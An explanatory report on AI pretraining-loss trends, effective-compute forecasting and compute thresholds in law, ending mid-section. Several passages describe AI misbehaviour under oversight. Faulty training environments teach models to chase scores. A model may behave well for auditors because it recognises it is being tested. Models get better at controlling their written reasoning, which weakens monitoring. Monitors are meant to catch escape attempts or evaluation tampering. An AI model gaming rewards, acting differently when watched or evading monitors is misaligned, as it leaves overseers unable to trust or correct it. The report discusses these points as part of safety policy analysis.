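OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and a model still unreleased in November reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 48% at a loss of 0.732.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

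The slow line averages over a period in which loss fell unevenly. Most of the fall before 2026 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss of 0.876.

Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test, with permission, and the same tokeniser. Developers using other tokenisers would have to report bits per byte for their results to be comparable.

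Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.279 in February 2025, Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model 0.225 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models and by 0.043 a year between the last two, which is about 2.4 times as fast. The decline in OpenAI's loss sped up much more.

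### Why the fall sped up

OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. gw (2026) gives a more detailed account in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For about two years OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply the accumulated research and then scale up on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but considers it the leading explanation.

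If OpenAI was releasing a backlog, the average over the whole period is a better guide to its pace than the steep line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model of November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. Anthropic's gentler curve is also consistent with this explanation, since a backlog at OpenAI would not have affected Anthropic.

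AI assistance is the main rival explanation. OpenAI says that automation played a smaller part in the acceleration, but that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A separate METR study of Anthropic, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), suggests a larger effect. METR had access to internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

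METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The study measured capability on well-defined tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about pretraining loss. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace. The same could be true of OpenAI.

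The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test contains little data and that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have a loss per token about 0.03 higher, which is more than a year of progress on the slow line. An uncorrected tokeniser change would therefore hide some of the progress made before 2026, but it could not produce the fall in 2026.

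A larger share of code in the training data could produce such a fall, because the test is entirely code. OpenAI warns that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. Microsoft's result makes it less likely that the fall comes only from familiarity with OpenAI's own code. If MAI-2 Base never trained on that code, familiarity can't explain its low loss, though more training on code in general still could.

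The backlog is the best-supported explanation for the start of the acceleration, since it agrees with OpenAI's account and with what is publicly known about the company's earlier difficulties. The fall should slow down in 2027 if it comes from a backlog, which will run out, but not if it comes from AI assistance, which should grow as the models improve.

### What a fall in loss is worth in compute

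Forecasters would like to convert these losses into effective compute. If the reducible loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ), going from a loss of L1 to a loss of L2 takes

((L1 − E)/(L2 − E))^(1/γ)

times as much effective compute. OpenAI has not published γ for its test, and it doesn't know the loss floor E. The table shows what a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, would be worth under different assumptions. An exponent of 0.18 matches the corrected Chinchilla constants, which come from different text.

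| Loss floor | γ = 0.18 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.4 | 7 times | 10 times | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 39 times | 82 times | 250 times |
| 0.7 | 1,050 times | 4,200 times | 34,000 times |

With an exponent of 0.15, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute if the floor is 0.4, and about 80 times as much if it is 0.6. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, falls by 29% with a floor of 0.4 (from 0.51 to 0.36) and by 48% with a floor of 0.6 (from 0.31 to 0.16). The published losses show only that the floor is below 0.732, though a floor of zero isn't plausible.

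Working out how much of the gain came from better algorithms and data requires knowing the models' raw compute as well as the floor. If GPT-6.2 Astra had used three times as much raw compute as GPT-4, for instance, better algorithms and data would account for the remaining 3.4-fold gain with a floor of 0.4, or 27-fold with a floor of 0.6.

The sevenfold acceleration becomes eight- to tenfold when measured by the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If the floor is 0.4 and the exponent 0.15, a fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.90 corresponds to effective compute growing 1.3-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year at a loss of 0.82 corresponds to 12-fold growth. With a floor of 0.6, the two rates are 1.6-fold and about 110-fold. The slower rates, 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, are far below most benchmark-based estimates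 of yearly progress. This fits thezvi's view that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

Forecasts also depend on the assumed loss floor. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist who wrote OpenAI's post, expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 4 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.4, but 46 times as much if it is 0.6.

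A developer could estimate the floor more precisely by training several models with one recipe and increasing amounts of compute. Suppose three such runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, had losses of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.72. The second drop is 73% of the first, so each tenfold increase leaves 73% of the loss above the floor. That gives an exponent of 0.14 and a floor of 0.51. Lowering the last loss by 0.005, to 0.715, would lower the estimated floor to 0.43, so a reliable estimate needs many runs and a large test set. A developer can't use OpenAI's published curve this way, because its models differ in recipe as well as compute.

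### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. 机器之心 reproduces the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
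| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and it can miss gains in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three OpenAI models compared, yet it scores below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. Among the three Claude models, scores rise by more than 10 points while the loss stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases capability without reducing the loss.

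The pattern continued in 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 although its loss was only 0.002 lower. Larger differences in loss still matter, as GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, scored 176.4. The two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

Capability gains and reductions in loss also accelerated at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR saw no acceleration of similar size in the index. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed the 2024 acceleration. Assuming that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in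 capability would have led to overly high expectations for 2026.

Several changes happened together in 2024, so it is hard to credit the gain to any one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute for each answer. One of the four measures it examined, an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which may explain the difference. If so, the size of the gain from post-training depends on the test, as it does for better data.

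### Converting post-training into compute

In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the efficiency multiplier applied to changes made after pretraining. Suppose ordinary models score 40% on a test when trained with 10^23 FLOP and 50% with 10^24. If teaching the smaller model to use a search engine raises its score to 46%, the gain is 10^0.6, or about 4-fold.

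"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" collects published results for techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper reports no new experiments, and the models it covers predate today's reasoning models. Its numbers are therefore mainly of historical interest, but its method of expressing gains as equivalent increases in training compute is still in use.

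Applying this method to o3 gives a result that depends heavily on how much more effective compute GPT-4.5 had than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, and o3 gained 22. This calculation assumes that the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 came from pretraining, and that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If GPT-4.5 had three times the effective compute of GPT-4o, the gain from o3's extra training would be 3^2.2, or about 11-fold. If it had ten times as much, the gain would be about 160-fold. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the ratio. The lower result is close to Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for the first reasoning methods.

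A scaling law for reinforcement learning avoids the detour through pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, from 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how scores improve during this stage. Their formula is

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The team used it to successfully predict the later scores of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early part. Some changes to the training method altered only efficiency, while others raised the ceiling.

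When a new method changes the ceiling, its gain is hard to convert into compute. In an invented example, two methods both start at 30% and have a Cmid of 10,000 chip-hours and a B of 1, but the old method has a ceiling of 60% and the new one 70%.

| Chip-hours with the new method | Score | Chip-hours the old method needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 2 |
| 25,000 | 58.6% | 200,000 | 8 |
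| 30,000 | 60% | No amount is enough | None |

The multiplier grows without limit as the score approaches the old ceiling, and no multiplier exists for scores above it. In that case, forecasters can report both scores, but they can't express the difference as an amount of compute. The same can happen in pretraining if better data or a new architecture lowers the loss floor.

The ceiling also depends on the base model, so adding the FLOP of pretraining and reinforcement learning into one total doesn't solve the problem. A developer with a weak base model might use its entire compute budget for reinforcement learning and never reach a score that a stronger base model passes early. A scaling law for both stages would need experiments that vary the compute for each stage separately, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with model size and data.

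Compute used when the model answers raises similar difficulties. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and an automatic check recognises correct solutions, it will solve the problem 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50. If its chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Snell, Lee and colleagues reported this kind of limit in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra compute when answering could let it outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was the better use of compute.

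Longer reasoning also adds compute to every answer, whereas training happens only once. Suppose a compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, can match a model trained with ten times as much compute by writing 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 200. This saves about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training, but each answer takes about 1.9 × 10^15 FLOP more than it would from the larger model. After roughly 6 billion answers, the extra compute equals the training compute saved. A compute-equivalent gain for a reasoning model therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of tokens the model wrote per answer.

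### A limit based on loss

OpenAI published its losses to support Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits, measured by loss and other quantities, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also wants shared standards for evaluating models near these limits, because he expects existing alignment audits to become less reliable and models to become more aware of being tested.

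He argues that loss, a single number, has tracked a very wide range of abilities, from GPT-2's coherent paragraphs to groundbreaking results in mathematics, which began at a loss of about 0.76. Developers and evaluators have to keep replacing benchmarks as models master them, but loss remains informative. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms and data. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called a loss limit much better than one based on compute alone. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which gives this argument some support.

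There may be little time to agree on a limit. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's fast rate, or in nearly a year and a half at the slow rate.

Kaplan shares the goal of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. His first objection to using loss as a limit follows from the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5, since any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements and lists gains outside pretraining among its difficulties.

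Developers could also make their loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or using text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. A developer could also leave the format of the test text slightly different from the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does almost no harm to the developer's business. But to lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

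Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A flaw in even one can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Anthropic has linked some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

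Kaplan cites automated alignment audits of four models from the same generation as evidence that larger base models are safer, though he calls this evidence preliminary. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may partly have been behaving well for the auditors. Results from four models from one company aren't enough to separate that effect from a real improvement in alignment.

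Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining has a danger of its own. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve at the same pace. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives attempts to escape a test environment or tamper with an evaluation as examples of what these monitors could catch. Pachocki's proposal depends on whether they will keep up, which is still an open question.

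Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would examine models before release, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to. He also supports having companies wait some days before using a new model to develop more capable AI. Capability can be scored only once a model exists, so without this delay a company could be using the model for research while evaluators were still testing it.

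## Extrapolating effective compute into forecasts

Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI will reach a given capability. They project the raw compute of future training runs, multiply it by a projected efficiency gain, and estimate what a model with that much effective compute could do.

### Growth in raw compute

In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan takes the current growth rate from Epoch AI's trends dashboard, as updated in February 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Since 2010, the rate has been four- to fivefold a year.

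For frontier models trained since 2018, Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute into more chips per cluster (1.7-fold a year), longer training runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). These multiply to about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but it had data for only 22 models.

Training runs can't keep getting 1.5 times longer every year, because a three-month run growing at that rate would last a full year after 3.4 years. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.3-fold, which is also how fast the world's total AI computing capacity has grown since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even that may be hard to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to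 Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Josh You told Transformer that a model with 100 times more compute every two years is unrealistic, but that one every three years might be feasible, which would take nearly fivefold growth a year.

The trend has also changed before. Epoch AI found that growth slowed around 2018 and suggests, without much confidence, that developers had until then been catching up with existing hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

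The fivefold annual rate describes growth in the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. Starting from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it gives about 10^27 FLOP for September 2025, which matches the highest estimates for that year's largest runs. Most leading models at the time were trained with less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Multiplying by the efficiency gain

If raw compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, effective compute grows by a factor of (g × h)^t in t years. The time it takes to grow M-fold is therefore

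t = ln M / ln(g × h)

The table shows how long a 1,000-fold rise takes if raw compute grows fivefold a year. The three efficiency rates cover most of the range of published estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a 1,000-fold rise | Growth in raw compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.5 times | 3.4 years | 250 times |
| 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 years | 61 times |
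| 10 times | 50 times | 1.8 years | 17 times |

Slower growth in raw compute has a smaller effect than this. If efficiency triples each year, cutting raw growth from fivefold to 3.3-fold a year lengthens the time to a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute from 2.6 years to 3.0.

The error grows quickly with the length of the forecast:

| Years ahead | Effective compute with 1.5-fold gains | With 3-fold gains | With 10-fold gains | Highest divided by lowest |
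|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 times | 15 times | 50 times | 7 |
| 2 | 56 times | 225 times | 2,500 times | 44 |
| 4 | 3,200 times | 51,000 times | 6.3 million times | 2,000 |

A forecaster who has the wrong rate is wrong in the same direction every year, so the error compounds. If the rate varied randomly around a known average, good and bad years would partly cancel. A typical error of a factor of 2 in one year would then grow to a factor of 4 after four years, compared with a factor of 16 if the error were constant.

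### From effective compute to a capability

The last step needs a scale that relates effective compute to what models can do. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a tenfold increase in compute with the same recipe adds about 0.39 points, so a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute adds about 1.16, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The result ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate the gain per tenfold increase.

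Single benchmarks are harder to extrapolate because their scores have a ceiling. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by around 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. If that trend continued in a straight line, a 1,000-fold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 80% to 116%, which is impossible.

Neither scale shows when AI could do a particular job, such as programming. To forecast that, many forecasters use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Forecasters then have to decide how long a horizon the job requires, which is largely a matter of judgement.

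### *Situational Awareness*

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He assumed that raw compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. He expected raw compute to reach 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's level by the end of 2027, and algorithmic efficiency to reach 10 to 1,000 times. His best guess for effective compute was about 100,000 times GPT-4's. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, and concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He counted gains from tool use, reasoning and similar improvements separately, as "unhobbling".

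So far, his forecast has been more accurate about capability than about its causes. At his rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would have grown about 250-fold in the 2.4 years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The difference between their scores on Ho and colleagues' scale corresponds to about 500-fold growth, or between 190- and 6,300-fold using the slopes of individual Llama families. But that scale includes gains from reasoning and other post-training, which he had left out of effective compute. GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's code as GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was much lower, but even that corresponds to only a 10- to 80-fold gain over GPT-4 under middling assumptions about the loss floor, whereas his rate implies about 3,000-fold by then.

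The deadline for his prediction about AI researchers is still a year away. In autumn 2026, Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions.

### The AI Futures Model

Aschenbrenner keeps his rates fixed until AI begins to automate research. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculates the efficiency gain instead. Effective compute is still training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but efficiency depends on research effort. Research effort combines human and AI programming, compute for experiments, and skill at choosing which experiments to run. More effective compute makes AI better at research, which raises efficiency further. The model also assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last and that growth in compute slows over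 time, which both counteract this effect.

The group sets how much effective compute is needed to automate programming by choosing a required time horizon and extending the relation between horizon and effective compute. Users can add a gap to account for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. They can also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. One critic objected that this assumption concerns only how the horizon relates to capability, so it gives no reason to expect capability itself to arrive sooner.

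When the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, gave late 2029 as his median date for AI that could do all of a leading company's programming. In spring 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, partly because the horizons of new models were growing faster than before. Other parameters give much later dates. In February 2026 METR published a simpler version by its researcher Thomas Kwa, which has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

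METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, about effective compute. The experts gave a median probability of 20% that its growth would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. In a scenario where evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Both groups thought that post-training was the part most likely to accelerate and that physical compute was unlikely to. OpenAI's pretraining losses imply an acceleration of more than threefold in 2026, but only compared with several unusually slow years.

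### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count the same gain twice, especially with data. Most published efficiency rates already include better data, so multiplying by a separate rate for data inflates the forecast. Even gains measured separately overlap. Patel and Han's yearly gains from data and from models multiply to 1.87, but the gain measured for both together was only 1.57. A four-year forecast using the product would be about twice as high as one using the joint measurement. Raw compute also includes dataset size, because compute is 6ND.

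Converting compute to capability can also count efficiency gains twice. A slope fitted to benchmark scores and raw compute across several years of models already includes some of the efficiency gain, so it should be used only with raw compute. Forecasts that use effective compute need a slope measured across models trained with the same recipe, such as those in a single Llama family.

An efficiency multiplier measured at one scale may be wrong at another, since some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Efficiency growth therefore depends partly on compute growth. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, with a factor of 2 that is the same at any scale and a factor of 1.5 that comes from the runs getting larger. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, the factor of 1.5 shrinks to about 1.26, and effective compute grows 6.3-fold a year. A forecaster who lowered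 only the compute rate would predict 7.5-fold growth, and after four years that forecast would be too high by a factor of two.

Compute and research are linked in another way, because researchers need compute for experiments. The analysis *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A simple formula shows why. Suppose the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

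√(labour × experiment compute)

Multiplying labour by 1.6 with the same compute then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26. If algorithms account for 70% of all progress and the rest continues as before, overall progress is about 1.19 times as fast. Under the formula, a shortage of chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the growth of training runs.

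Trends can also break when developers change their methods. As reasoning models arrived, Anthropic's Jack Clark, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that scaling now had to include the compute a model uses after training. A forecaster who counted only training compute would have missed this change. The opposite mistake is to treat a one-time jump as a permanent increase in the rate. If an index rises by 6 points a year and a new method adds another 6 points once, the index gains an average of 9 points a year over a two-year period that includes the jump. Extending that average for three more years predicts a gain of 27 points, when the underlying rate would bring 18.

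### The acceleration of 2024

Forecasts that assume a constant growth rate can fail badly, as recent evidence shows. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, going from 127 for that month's version of GPT-4 Turbo to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Older scores on Epoch's index are imprecise (the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133), so the exact size of the index's acceleration is uncertain.

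In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted results up to six months later. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the higher rate is steady or still increasing. Those three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

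Raw compute doesn't explain the change, because most leading models of the period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Efficiency gains must have sped up, at least if they include post-training. A forecast from early 2024 that multiplied the usual growth in compute by the usual gain in efficiency would have overestimated compute and underestimated capability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

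In spring 2026, a surge in compute was still a possible explanation for the latest acceleration. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger.

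METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) largely rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration in Anthropic's overall progress. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR concluded from the company's internal data that training compute had not begun to grow faster. More compute still contributed to the progress.

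Other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, an acceleration of this size requires an enormous change in the rate of efficiency gains. The table starts from raw compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold each year. These rates are illustrative, since Anthropic's own aren't public.

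| Acceleration in capability | Growth in effective compute per year | Efficiency gain needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 times | 3 times |
| 1.4 times | 44 times | 9 times |
| 1.9 times | 172 times | 34 times |

A 34-fold yearly gain is above nearly all published estimates, including those that count post-training. Anthropic's efficiency may have improved that fast. The index may also not be a straight line in effective compute, or it may exaggerate the gain. METR itself warns that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify. A ninefold gain, which matches the estimate for all developers, would be much less surprising.

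METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration applies to autumn 2026, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's contribution is hard to measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code is of equal quality, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. Under the square-root formula above, doubling labour would make algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast.

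Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster.

Even people who expected AI to speed up research underestimated how much it would do so in 2026. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

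### Extrapolating capability directly

Since the efficiency rate is so uncertain, a forecaster could leave out compute and extend a trend in capability instead. Benchmark scores are public, while developers conceal their compute. A capability trend also includes the effects of better data and post-training, and the forecaster doesn't have to convert compute into capability. These are strong reasons to use this method for forecasts of a year or less. In late 2024, a forecaster who had noticed that reasoning models were improving faster could have projected the next six months without knowing how many FLOP any of them used.

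However, direct extrapolation relies entirely on the benchmark. Naam compared time horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how AI performs inside two companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Some difference is expected, because an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster than the people whose times the benchmark uses. Naam finds that the gap is also widening, which would make the benchmark's trend wrong as well as its level. Forecasts based on effective compute have the same problem if they use time horizons for their last step, as the AI Futures Model does.

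The main reason to keep compute in the forecast is that a capability trend contains no information about its causes, so it can't show what would happen if chip production slowed or a law limited the size of training runs. Reasoning about compute can at least suggest when a trend should change. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, reports that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow so quickly. Anthropic's scores accelerated in 2026, which is evidence against the prediction so far, although they measure something different from time horizons and the slowdown could still come in 2027.

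## How laws define, count and disclose training compute

Laws that impose duties based on training compute count raw FLOP. They don't adjust the total for better algorithms, better data or overtraining, so a model can exceed a legal threshold partly because its developer used compute inefficiently.

The 10^26 threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models with more compute than that had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three US states and South Korea have since adopted 10^26. The European Union uses two lower thresholds.

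| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | The model can generate language, or images or video from text | In use since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the result | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
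| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | More duties for large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology and a serious potential impact | In force |

### The two European lines

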